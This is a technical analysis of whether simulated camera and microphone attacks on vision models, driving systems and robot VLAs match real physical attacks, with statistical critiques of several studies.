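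If the drops in mAP vary between detectors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the test would detect a true gap of 0.06 (1.2 × 0.05) between real and simulated attacks four times out of five. It would detect a gap of 0.04 slightly less than half the time, and a gap of 0.03 about three times in ten. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with 80 per cent power would take 45 detectors in each group, according to *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a guide from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge.

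The true spread may well be larger than 0.05. Zhang and colleagues separately tested simulated strips on public images and found that mAP50 fell by 0.13 for YOLOv8, 0.32 for DETR and 0.35 for Mask R-CNN. The standard deviation of these drops is about 0.12, although three models are too few for a good estimate. With that much spread, the test would reach 80 per cent power only for a gap of at least about 0.14, which is larger than YOLOv8's entire drop.

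### Comparing each detector with itself

Detectors differ greatly from one another, which makes the gap between real and simulated images harder to see in an unpaired test. A paired test removes those differences by comparing each detector's result on the real images with its result on the simulated ones. The drops in this example are invented.

| Detector | Drop on real attacks | Drop on simulated attacks | Difference |
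|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.195 | 0.025 |

An unpaired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.74, because the average gap of 0.025 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.10 within each column. A paired t-test gives about 0.003, because all four differences are close to 0.025. The simulator understates the damage to every detector, but the unpaired result alone could lead a reader to conclude that it was accurate.

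The Mann-Whitney test that Zhang and colleagues used is unpaired, so it does not account for which real and simulated scores belong to the same model. The usual paired alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Liao and colleagues do not say whether their t-test was paired. If it was, their result is considerably stronger than the power calculation above implies. With twelve pairs, a paired t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences, and those differences may vary much less than the drops do. In the example, their standard deviation is only 0.006.

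Zhang and colleagues' p-values suggest that a paired test might find differences between real and simulated images. Thirteen of the 18 are below 0.2, and only one is above 0.4. If there were no true difference and the two groups of models were unrelated, the p-values would tend to spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should be even higher here, because the same models appear in both groups, which makes the groups more alike. If the models' scores on real and simulated images have a correlation of 0.8, a difference that gives a p-value of 0.15 in an unpaired t-test with 11 models per group would give one below 0.01 in a paired test.

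That suggests a consistent gap but does not establish one. The 18 tests reuse the same photographs and overlapping scores, so a single chance difference could have lowered many of the p-values together. The tests also do not show which set was harder for the models. The teams could use the scores they already have to run a paired test, which would address both the size and the direction of the gap.

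They could also pair the results by image, since each simulated picture copies the faults of a particular real one. Some photographs are difficult for any detector because they are crowded or the strips happen to cover the important objects, and comparing each real image with its own copy would remove this variation too. mAP is unreliable for a single picture, so the comparison would need a simpler measure, such as the share of objects found. The analysis would also have to account for the dependence between the 12 detectors' results on the same photograph. Neither team reports an image-by-image test.

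### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that two things are practically the same can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a standard introduction to it.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 mAP in either direction. One test starts by assuming that simulated attacks understate the drop by at least 0.05, and the other by assuming that they overstate it by at least that much. If researchers can reject both assumptions at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the true gap is smaller than 0.05. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap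 lies entirely within the margin.

For the four invented detectors, the paired interval runs from 0.018 to 0.032. It excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant, but it lies well inside the margin, so the simulator passes the equivalence test. The unpaired interval, calculated from the same detectors and scores, runs from −0.115 to 0.165. It is compatible with both no gap and gaps far larger than the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

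This choice of test can change a project's conclusions. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 results from a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments, all of which researchers had interpreted as showing no effect. The project had counted 11 of the 15 as successfully repeated because both the original and the new p-values were above 0.05. Using an equivalence test with a generous margin, Pawel and colleagues could confirm only four, and the remaining 11 of the 15 were inconclusive.

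The margin should come from the purpose of the simulation, and researchers should fix it before they see the results. A margin of 0.05 might be acceptable for finding out whether a detector is badly vulnerable, but it would be too wide for some comparisons between models. When Liao and colleagues tested three driving models on severe simulated attacks in clear weather, the models scored 0.250, 0.255 and 0.291. An error of 0.05 could change their order if it did not affect all three equally. Neither team set a margin or ran an equivalence test.

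### What the results do support

The authors have evidence besides the p-values. In both studies, the models' scores fell further as the number of strips rose, on real and simulated images alike. Liao and colleagues also found that the drops followed a consistent pattern across their detectors, which included single-stage, multi-stage and transformer designs. Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison from boxes around objects to outlines of them. A simulator whose strips had little effect on the models, or one that ruined every picture, would probably have failed these checks.

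The trend with severity is the weaker part of this evidence. More strips cover more of the picture, so adding almost any kind of strip, even a plain grey bar, would lower scores further. The pattern across detectors is more informative because it suggests that the same models are fragile on simulated and real images. Liao and colleagues judged this similarity from the trend lines in their charts and did not report a correlation.

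The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a measure for this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality. It complements a test of the average gap. In the invented example, the correlation between the real and simulated drops is above 0.99, even though the simulator understates every drop.

Tests with simulated weather show why researchers need to check this correlation separately for each kind of fault. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation models on driving images with artificial faults and on images taken in real bad weather. The average score over 15 artificial faults had a correlation of 0.759 with the score in real conditions. For snow, the correlation was 0.867, although the artificial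 snow did not look much like real snow to a person. For fog, it was only 0.349, and scores on artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680.

The frost result also shows that two different faults can produce similar patterns across models. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of programs that count people in crowds, found an even closer match between simulated lens flare and simulated haze. The programs ranked in nearly the same order under both, with a correlation of 0.944. The researchers kept both faults in the test because similar patterns do not imply that the programs fail for the same reasons.

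Detectors can rank differently on real and simulated images even when the scenes are the same. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) rebuilt real drives in a three-dimensional model of two Korean districts and generated a realistic image to match each camera frame. It then tested three detectors, trained on real frames, on both sets of images. PETR did best on the real frames, with a mAP of 60.4 per cent against 53.4 for DETR3D, but on the generated frames DETR3D beat PETR by 37.0 to 35.5. Copying a colour strip onto an existing photograph changes far less than generating a whole street, so it should distort the results less, but a researcher who wants to choose between models needs to measure that distortion.

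The existing evidence is more reassuring for finding severe weaknesses. DETR lost 0.32 of its mAP50 on simulated strips, so a simulation error of 0.06 would not change the conclusion that strips seriously impair it. The same error would matter much more for a model whose simulated loss was 0.08.

### When equal scores hide different errors

Even a perfect match in average scores would not fully test effect fidelity, because a detector can miss different objects in the real and simulated attack images. For example, in a street picture with two pedestrians and two cars, it might miss the pedestrian crossing the road in the real attack image, but find both pedestrians and miss a parked car in the simulated one.

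| Object | Real attack | Simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | missed | found |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | found | found |
| Car ahead | found | found |
| Parked car | found | missed |

If there are no false detections, average precision on the real image is 0.5 for pedestrians and 1 for cars, so mAP50 is 0.75. On the simulated image, average precision is 1 for pedestrians and 0.5 for cars, so mAP50 is again 0.75. No paired or unpaired test of average scores could distinguish these results, yet only the error on the real image, where the detector misses half the pedestrians, might lead a vehicle to hit someone.

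Real attacks in the bridge study had a similar effect. Faster R-CNN lost roughly a third of its score on both sets of images, mostly by missing cars on the street and making false detections on the monitor. Channel replacement could plausibly cause this kind of mismatch, because a detector might find a white van that keeps its colour in the simulated image but miss it when a real strip turns it purple.

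*Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) proposes a measure that compares individual objects. For each object, it computes the IoU between the true box and the detector's best box, once in the real photograph and once in the simulated version. It then averages the absolute differences between the two IoUs over all objects. A perfect match gives 0. In the street example, if the detector's boxes have an IoU of 0.9 for every object it finds and 0 for those it misses, the four differences are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.9, and the average is 0.45. Because the differences are absolute, the missed pedestrian and the missed car do not cancel out.

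Chen and Negrut used the measure to choose between two ways of simulating moonlike terrain. A detector trained on real photographs of rocks gave an average difference of 0.23 for one method and 0.32 for the other, so they judged the first more realistic. The real and simulated views did not line up exactly, so they had to use a special procedure to match the rocks. With copied colour strips, the objects are in nearly the same places, so the researcher would only need to allow for the upward shift from lost rows.

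Several other measurements would show whether a detector makes the same errors on both sets:

- the share of objects missed in either version that the detector missed in both (none out of two in the example)
- the same overlap for false objects and for wrong labels
- separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and for near and distant objects
- the correlation, from image to image, between the number of objects lost to the real attack and to its simulated copy.

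The simplest measure is the share of objects with the same outcome in the real and simulated images, but it can be misleading when the detector still finds most objects under attack. Suppose the detector misses ten of 100 objects in the real images and a completely different ten in the simulated ones. The outcomes agree for 80 per cent of the objects. If the detector missed ten at random in each set, the outcomes would agree for 82 per cent on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when outcomes agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

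Some disagreement is inevitable, because a detector may find a faint object in one photograph and miss it in the next even without an attack. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), Elmquist, Serban and Negrut also compare real images with other real images, which shows how much variation to expect without simulation. Zhang and colleagues' two clean photographs of each picture could provide such a baseline. A baseline for attacked images would be harder to get, because repeating the interference would not usually destroy the same rows.

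## Testing driving perception on simulated attack datasets

After comparing channel replacement with the monitor recordings, Liao and colleagues used the method to simulate attacks on a much larger set of driving images, 10,000 from the BDD100K validation set. They then ran three driving models on these images. The strips lowered vehicle-detection scores by about 8 to 22 per cent at the mildest of three levels and by about 56 to 71 per cent at the strongest. Drivable-area scores fell much less, by about 1 to 3 per cent at the mildest level and 11 to 14 per cent at the strongest.

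### The BDD100K attack dataset

Liao and colleagues left out undefined categories of weather, scene and time of day, and some small ones, then randomly divided each remaining category into four equal sets. They left one set clean and gave the others 1 to 6 colour strips per image (mild), 7 to 12 (moderate) or 13 to 20 (severe). The dataset contains no other faults, so it does not cover the rainbow bands that Zhang and colleagues later produced on CMOS sensors.

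The three models, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, each detect vehicles and mark drivable road with a single network. All three were trained on BDD100K with cars, buses, trucks and trains merged into one "vehicle" class, so the results do not cover pedestrians or cyclists. The confidence threshold was only 0.001, so even boxes with very low confidence counted towards average precision. A driving system would normally ignore such boxes, so the scores do not show how many vehicles it would miss in use.

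The table shows the average drop in score across the three models, as a percentage of the score on clean images. Detection scores are mAP50, and drivable-area scores are mean IoU (mIoU).

| Category | Images per level (about) | Detection: mild | Detection: moderate | Detection: severe | Drivable area: mild | Drivable area: moderate | Drivable area: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,337 | 13.7 | 41.4 | 65.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
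| Rainy | 185 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 56.3 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Snowy | 192 | 11.4 | 33.5 | 62.1 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| Partly cloudy | 185 | 14.0 | 45.4 | 66.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Overcast | 310 | 10.3 | 40.5 | 64.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Highway | 625 | 21.7 | 52.6 | 70.9 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| City street | 1,528 | 10.3 | 35.8 | 59.3 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Residential | 313 | 11.8 | 37.8 | 60.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
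| Night | 982 | 14.7 | 39.1 | 63.7 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Dawn | 195 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 65.1 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Daytime | 1,315 | 13.1 | 39.8 | 62.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 13.1 |

HybridNets' detection score in clear weather fell from 0.755 to 0.647, 0.439 and 0.250, which are relative losses of 14, 42 and 67 per cent. Liao and colleagues report the losses as 10.8, 31.6 and 50.5 per cent, but these figures are percentage points.

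### Highways, snow and city streets

Detection scores fell by the largest percentage on highway pictures at every level. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets force a model to attend to fine detail, which makes it harder to disrupt, while highways are simpler, but they did not test this. Distance could also explain the result, because a far-off car covers so few rows that a single strip can hide all of it, while part of a nearby car usually remains visible above or below the strip. Separate scores for small and large vehicles would help decide between the two explanations.

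The conclusion that detection suffers least in snow holds only at the moderate level. The loss was smallest in overcast scenes at the mild level and in rainy scenes at the severe level. The moderate result also depends on an unusual score of 0.575 for HybridNets in snow. In the other ten categories, HybridNets' moderate score is 0.029 to 0.049 below A-YOLOM's, but in snow it is 0.058 above. A score of 0.475 would fit the pattern, so the published figure may be a mistake. With 0.475, the average loss in snow would be 37.8 per cent, and rain would be the least harmful weather at the moderate level too.

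The snow score also affects the comparison between models. Liao and colleagues averaged each model's detection losses by weather, scene and time of day, and A-YOLOM had the smallest loss in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, moderate attacks grouped by weather, HybridNets lost 38.6 per cent and A-YOLOM 39.1. Changing the snow score to 0.475 would raise HybridNets' loss to 41.2 per cent, giving A-YOLOM the smallest loss in all nine.

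City streets had the smallest detection loss of the three scene types at every level, as Liao and colleagues report. They also call city streets the least affected for drivable-area segmentation, but residential streets lost slightly less at the mild level. Rain was the least harmful weather for drivable-area segmentation at every level, as they found.

Many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because each level uses different pictures. Suppose the snowy pictures in the mild set were slightly easier than those in the clean set, so that HybridNets would have scored 0.02 higher on them without an attack. Its loss on snow would then look 2.6 percentage points too small, which is more than the 1.1-point gap between snow and overcast at that level. Dawn has the smallest detection loss of all 11 categories at the mild level but the third largest at the moderate level, which is hard to explain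 by the light alone.

A simulator can avoid this problem by adding every level of attack to the same picture. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving clips with artificial camera faults, pairs each degraded clip with its clean original. Using the same design for colour strips would remove the differences between sets and give each level four times as many pictures.

The categories also differ in ways their names don't describe. Without an attack, HybridNets scored 0.800 in rain and 0.755 in clear weather. Rain is unlikely to help a detector, so the clear-weather pictures must be harder for some other reason. They may include more night or highway scenes, where scores without an attack were lowest. A difference in the table between two types of weather may therefore be due to the road or the time of day.

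### Drivable road and the oncoming lane

The losses for drivable area are small partly because of how mIoU is calculated. It averages the IoU over all classes, here presumably drivable and non-drivable, and the non-drivable part of a picture is usually large and easy to classify. If drivable road covers 20 per cent of a picture and the model misses 15 per cent of that road, the IoU is 0.85 for the road and 0.96 for everything else, an average of 0.91. If an attack makes the model miss 35 per cent of the road, the two values fall to 0.65 and 0.92, and the average to 0.78. The model then misses more than twice as much road, but the score drops by only about 13 per cent, much as in the severe tests.

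The simulator may also distort the road surface too little, because channel replacement barely tints grey asphalt. Real strips might therefore disrupt drivable-area segmentation more than the simulated ones did in these tests.

Liao and colleagues illustrate two potentially dangerous errors. In the first, the model marks the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack, and a planner that relied on this output could steer into oncoming traffic. In the second, the area that the model marks as drivable shrinks sharply. They do not report how often either error occurred, and mIoU does not reveal the frequency, because wrongly marking an oncoming lane lowers the score no more than wrongly marking an equally large piece of pavement.

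Liao and colleagues also examined both examples with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. In the oncoming-lane example, the highlighted areas shifted to the wrong parts of the scene. In the other example, the road's influence fell even under a mild attack but partly recovered as the attack grew stronger. They speculate that stronger attacks disturb several parts of the network at once and that the effects partly cancel out. However, the strips may have fallen in less harmful places at the higher attack levels, and one example is not enough to rule this out.

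### The same kind of strip on other vision tasks

In their simulation paper, Zhang and colleagues applied row dropping to public images and tested a wider range of tasks, with three models for each. The percentages are from the paper, so some differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task and score | Model | Clean | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 31% |
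| | Inception v3 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16% |
| | ViT | 0.70 | 0.55 | 21% |
| Face recognition, accuracy | FaceNet | 0.45 | 0.35 | 22% |
| | ArcFace | 0.84 | 0.77 | 9% |
| | AdaFace | 0.87 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Depth estimation, SSIM | BTS | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1% |
| | DPT | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1% |
| | Depth Anything | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Object detection, mAP50 | YOLOv8 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 19% |
| | Mask R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.34 | 51% |
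| | DETR | 0.63 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Instance segmentation, mAP50 | SOLOv2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 49% |
| | Mask R-CNN | 0.53 | 0.25 | 53% |
| | RTMDet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detection and instance segmentation are the most vulnerable tasks, probably because a model has to locate each object as well as recognise it. The largest losses were in those tasks, but RTMDet lost a smaller share of its score than any of the three classifiers, and YOLOv8 lost a smaller share than two of them. With only three models per task, the choice of model seems to matter about as much as the task. Percentage losses are also hard to compare across tasks, because losing a tenth of an accuracy score is not equivalent to losing a tenth of mAP50.

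Depth estimation, in which a model judges the distance to each part of the scene, appears almost immune. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because they used the ground truth to mask the predictions. The masking means that errors in areas with no measured distance do not affect the score. Depending on how the program handles the masked areas, it could also make errors elsewhere look smaller. If 70 per cent of the patches were blank in both the prediction and the truth, and so matched perfectly, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the remaining patches would lower the overall SSIM only from 0.94 to 0.91.

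SSIM is also a poor measure of distance error because it mainly compares patterns. A model that overestimated every distance by 20 per cent would still score about 0.97. For a car judging when to brake, the error in metres would be much more informative, especially for vehicles and pedestrians ahead.

### What a severity level measures

The three levels in the BDD100K dataset (3, 10 and 20 strips) come from the laboratory settings of the monitor experiment, and nobody knows how often a real attacker would produce each one. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* sets the number of strips in advance to represent the share of time the attacker's equipment can transmit.

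The simulated "moderate" range doesn't match the real average of 6 strips, which also affects the scores. If the three simulated sets average the midpoints of their ranges (3.5, 9.5 and 16.5 strips), HybridNets' clear-weather score falls by about 0.03 per extra strip. Linear interpolation between the mild and moderate results gives a score of about 0.56 at 6 strips, a loss of 26 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in the moderate test.

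The number of strips is also an incomplete measure of damage. Ten strips of 10 rows each cover 14 per cent of a 720-row picture, while ten strips of 40 rows cover 56 per cent. The scene matters too. A-YOLOM, which builds on YOLOv8, lost about 40 per cent of its detection score with 7 to 12 strips in traffic, roughly twice what YOLOv8 lost with 1 to 20 strips in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two studies used different pictures, training and simulators, any of which could explain the gap.

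Estimating risk from the scores would require knowing how often each severity level occurs. As a rough illustration, if all three levels were equally common, HybridNets' average detection score in clear weather would be about 0.45. If 80 per cent of attacks were mild, 15 per cent moderate and 5 per cent severe, it would be about 0.60. Nothing in the tests favours either figure. A full estimate would also require the chance that someone attacks the car and the chance that a missed vehicle leads to a crash.

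Some comparisons between models do not depend on these unknowns. A-YOLOM had the highest detection score of the three models in every category at every level, apart from the doubtful snow result. It would therefore be the best choice for detecting vehicles under simulated strips of this kind, however common each level is. For drivable area, A-YOLOM scored highest on clean pictures in 5 of the 11 categories, but YOLOP scored highest in all 11 under severe attack. In those 5 categories, choosing between the two on clean scores alone would have meant picking the model that did worse under severe attack.

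### Whether artificial faults predict real ones

Researchers have been testing models on artificial weather and ordinary camera faults for longer than on simulated attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 between models' average scores on artificial faults and their scores in real bad weather, so the artificial scores account for about 58 per cent of the variation between models. That is useful for a first selection, but individual models could still rank quite differently on the road.

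The match was poorest for darkness, where scores on artificially changed brightness had a correlation of only 0.270 with scores on real night images. The standard brightness fault makes a picture lighter, so it is an odd substitute for night. A model's worst score over the 15 artificial faults predicted its score on real faults slightly better than its average score did. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) includes the same comparison and recommends using artificial faults to avoid the effort of collecting real ones, but the weak results for night and fog are a reason not to apply that advice to every fault.

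Attack severity in these tests is also chosen for convenience. Agnihotri and colleagues used the third of five severity levels because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong for the models. The third level makes differences between models easier to see, but its use here is not evidence that it is common on the road.

A similar check for colour strips could begin with the 94 pairs of photographs from the bridge. If models that do well on the simulated BDD100K images also did well on those real attacks, the dataset would help predict how models rank outside the laboratory. The test would need far more than three models.

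### Models that plan the drive

A falling detection score does not show how the car would drive. Newer driving models often plan a path directly from camera images. Some of them, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), are built on a language model and can also take written instructions. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten families of driving VLA under ordinary camera faults. Its main test, NAVSIM, contains 12,146 scenes and scores a planned four-second path from 0 to 100.

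Models' scores on clean pictures were a poor guide to their scores under these faults. Adding artificial snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models, a rank correlation of (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38. The vision-language-action model AutoVLA beat OneVL on clean pictures, by 89.48 to 88.93, but OneVL had the higher average across blur, dimming, motion blur, compression and noise, by 87.96 to 83.92.

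Comparing models only by how much their scores drop can also mislead. One version of the model NoRD started at 76.57, below AutoVLA's lowest score in any of the five conditions, 80.41. A table of percentage losses alone would still make NoRD look like the better choice, because it lost only 0.30 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise.

These faults cover the whole picture, but Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested whether the location of the damage matters. They chose 691 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist near the human driver's path. They then placed glare or a dirty patch either over that road user or on the far side of the picture, at the same height and severity. For each of three driving VLAs, they compared the paths planned with and without the damage in the same scene.

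Image damage changed the plans when it hid the road user but barely changed them when it was elsewhere. The AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA models kept their speed or sped up, and AutoVLA's plans led to more collisions. Qwen-Drive slowed down, but collided more often in fog. In one scene, covering a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead with a dirty patch led to a plan in which the car accelerated and reached the pedestrian.

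Colour strips need a similar test, because two pictures with the same number of strips may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Researchers cannot move a strip sideways off the road user, because it runs across the whole picture. If they moved it up or down, they would need to allow for the change in which parts of the road or sky it covers. Guo and Song also found that damage to the latest frame alone had little effect on safety when the model's earlier frames were clean. A strip in a single frame may therefore matter less to such a model than the same strip in every frame.

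A small rise in average path error can hide large changes in a driving model's output. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that explains its driving plans in words, on 1,996 scenes with artificial noise, fog and changes in lighting. The strongest noise raised the average distance between the planned and actual paths only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, but it changed the explanation in 52.7 per cent of scenes and, on a separate measure, moved 70.6 per cent of the plans by more than 5 metres.

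That measure appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. Across all the faults, it averaged 21.8 metres (about 2.7 per point) when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres (about 0.5 per point) when it did not. The average error barely changed, so some of the altered plans must have been closer to the actual path and others farther from it.

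### Simulated strips in a closed-loop test

The studies of VLAs described above mostly score a plan against a recording, so the car's mistakes don't affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the perception output steers the vehicle, and the vehicle's movement changes what the sensors record next, so errors can build up. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles that use large AI models, argues that when this can happen, the size of a change to the pixels is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

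*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models in the CARLA driving simulator, using Liao and colleagues' colour-strip simulator for the attacks. The models, Transfuser and Interfuser, both combine cameras with lidar. Each drove the same 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, with strips in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2.

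| Model | Frames attacked | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | every frame | 13.0 | 69.9 | 0.3 |
| | every 4th | 13.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | every 11th | 60.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser | every frame | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| | every 4th | 100 | 42.0 | 12.6 |
| | every 11th | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 |

The scores do not fall steadily as the attack becomes stronger or more frequent. Sahu and colleagues suggest that this is because the strips covered important objects only some of the time. Random variation in traffic is another likely cause. The scores are consistent with single runs, because each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and Transfuser's score of 12.96 in two of the low-severity tests is what four collisions would give (100 × 0.6⁴). One more or one fewer collision would change that score greatly.

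Interfuser scored higher in three of the nine attacked runs than in the run without an attack. In that run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route, while it completed the route in all nine attacked runs.

A very low score can mean that the car barely moved, not that it crashed. Transfuser scored 0.3 under the strongest continuous attack because it completed only 0.263 per cent of the route, about 3 metres, with no recorded infraction. It scored 13.0 under the weakest attack because it finished the route but had four collisions, though this run would probably have hurt more people than the first.

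Simulated acoustic blur gave a clearer pattern than colour strips, with scores falling as more frames were blurred. Transfuser scored 36 with every eleventh frame blurred, 18 with every fourth and 0.1 with every frame. Interfuser scored 70, 26.1 and 1.5 in the same settings. To find out whether colour strips have a similar trend, researchers would need to repeat each setting many times with different traffic and strip positions, and compare the spread of the scores with that of repeated clean runs.

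## Repeating simulated attacks on physical systems

The CARLA tests simulated both the car and the attack. Lu and colleagues simulated six camera attacks and two microphone attacks on robot-control models, then used real signals to attack a real robot arm in the same eight ways. They report "strong alignment" between the two sets of results. Their figures support this for the microphone attacks, but under the camera attacks the real arm failed far more often than the simulated one.

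### The simulated and real robot

The four models are vision-language-action models, like those in the driving tests, but they output arm movements instead of a path. The simulated tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. Its four groups of tasks vary the positions of the objects, the objects themselves, the goal, or the number of steps.

Most of the camera simulations are simple. The laser-blinding program blends each picture with a recorded laser pattern, and its strong setting keeps only 10 per cent of the scene. The light-projection program pastes a semi-transparent image onto the picture, and the program for the laser colour strip adds colour to the middle third of the rows. None of the programs simulates automatic exposure.

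Lu and colleagues ran the physical trials on a Franka Panda arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. They fine-tuned the models on one hour of remote-controlled demonstrations, then gave each model ten attempts under each attack to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The percentages in the table are the lowest and highest success rates among LIBERO's four task groups at the strong setting. The number after them is how many of the ten attempts on the real arm succeeded.

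| Camera attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–88%; 5 | 95–98%; 8 | 85–99%; 10 | 60–97%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 6–88%; 0 | 24–78%; 0 | 36–85%; 0 |
| Light projection | 11–67%; 0 | 81–98%; 1 | 77–98%; 1 | 59–98%; 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 16–65%; 0 | 90–99%; 0 | 81–99%; 6 | 54–99%; 0 |
| Frame truncation | 0–8%; 0 | 27–96%; 0 | 45–95%; 0 | 48–95%; 0 |
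| Laser colour strip | 0–12%; 0 | 52–95%; 0 | 40–96%; 3 | 51–94%; 0 |
| Acoustic blur | 0%; 0 | 9–91%; 0 | 31–83%; 1 | 41–96%; 0 |

The simulated success rate averaged 59 per cent across all models, task groups and camera attacks, while the real arm succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts, or 5 per cent. Two of the models, π0 and π0-fast, both averaged 75 per cent under simulated camera attacks, but on the real arm π0 succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts and π0-fast in none.

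The simulated and real results partly agree. OpenVLA was the most fragile model in the simulator and never completed the task under a real camera attack. Of the attacks on π0, colour strips did the least harm in both settings. The trials support "strong alignment" if it means that attacks which disrupt a simulated robot can also disrupt a real one, but they do not support using the simulated rates to predict how often the real arm will fail.

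The simulated and physical results match much better for the microphone attacks. One attack drowned out the spoken instruction, and the other added a false instruction telling the robot not to move. The simulated rates here are averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Drowned out: simulator | Drowned out: arm | False instruction: simulator | False instruction: arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
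| OpenVLA | 0% | 0 of 10 | 47% | 3 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 62% | 7 of 10 | 2% | 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 18% | 0 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 38% | 3 of 10 | 86% | 9 of 10 |

Across these eight pairs, the correlation between the simulated and real rates is 0.97. A likely reason is that speech-recognition software converts the sound to text before the model receives it, so errors in the simulated sound don't matter if the text comes out the same. Camera pictures go to the model without being converted to text, so errors in a simulated picture can affect the robot's movements.

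### How much chance could explain

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If the arm's true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95 per cent interval, when

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

A result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31 per cent, and a result of 1 out of 10 with a true rate of up to about 45 per cent.

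Chance variation of that size does not explain the largest gaps. Under simulated frame truncation, π0's lowest success rate was 44.8 per cent, on the long tasks. A robot with that rate would fail every trial in only about one of every 380 sets of ten. Under simulated light projection, OpenVLA-OFT's lowest success rate was 81.4 per cent. A robot with that rate would succeed at most once in ten trials in about two of every million sets.

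Other gaps are less certain. π0 succeeded in 6 of 10 trials under real colour strips, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. That range includes the 81 per cent it scored on LIBERO's long tasks, but the real task, moving one block, is more like the short tasks, where π0 scored 95 per cent or more.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the equipment were set unusually high, all ten attempts would be affected. More attempts would reduce the role of chance but not this shared error. Running more attempts is feasible, since the robot test in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) had 50 per condition. A result of 0 out of 50 would give an upper limit of about 7 per cent.

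### What else differed between the two tests

The real attacks may have been stronger than the simulated ones. The simulator's settings control features of the image, such as the weight of a laser pattern or the share of rows removed, and real equipment has no directly corresponding controls. Lu and colleagues write that they used the parameters found in simulation, but they do not explain how they converted them or compare real attack images with simulated ones.

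Even the simulated scale is doubtful for colour strips. The program divides the picture's height by the chosen number and recolours alternate stripes, so a higher setting makes the stripes thinner but doesn't cover more of the picture. No setting would therefore match a real attack that discoloured more of the picture. π0 averaged 92, 92 and 93 per cent at the weak, medium and strong settings.

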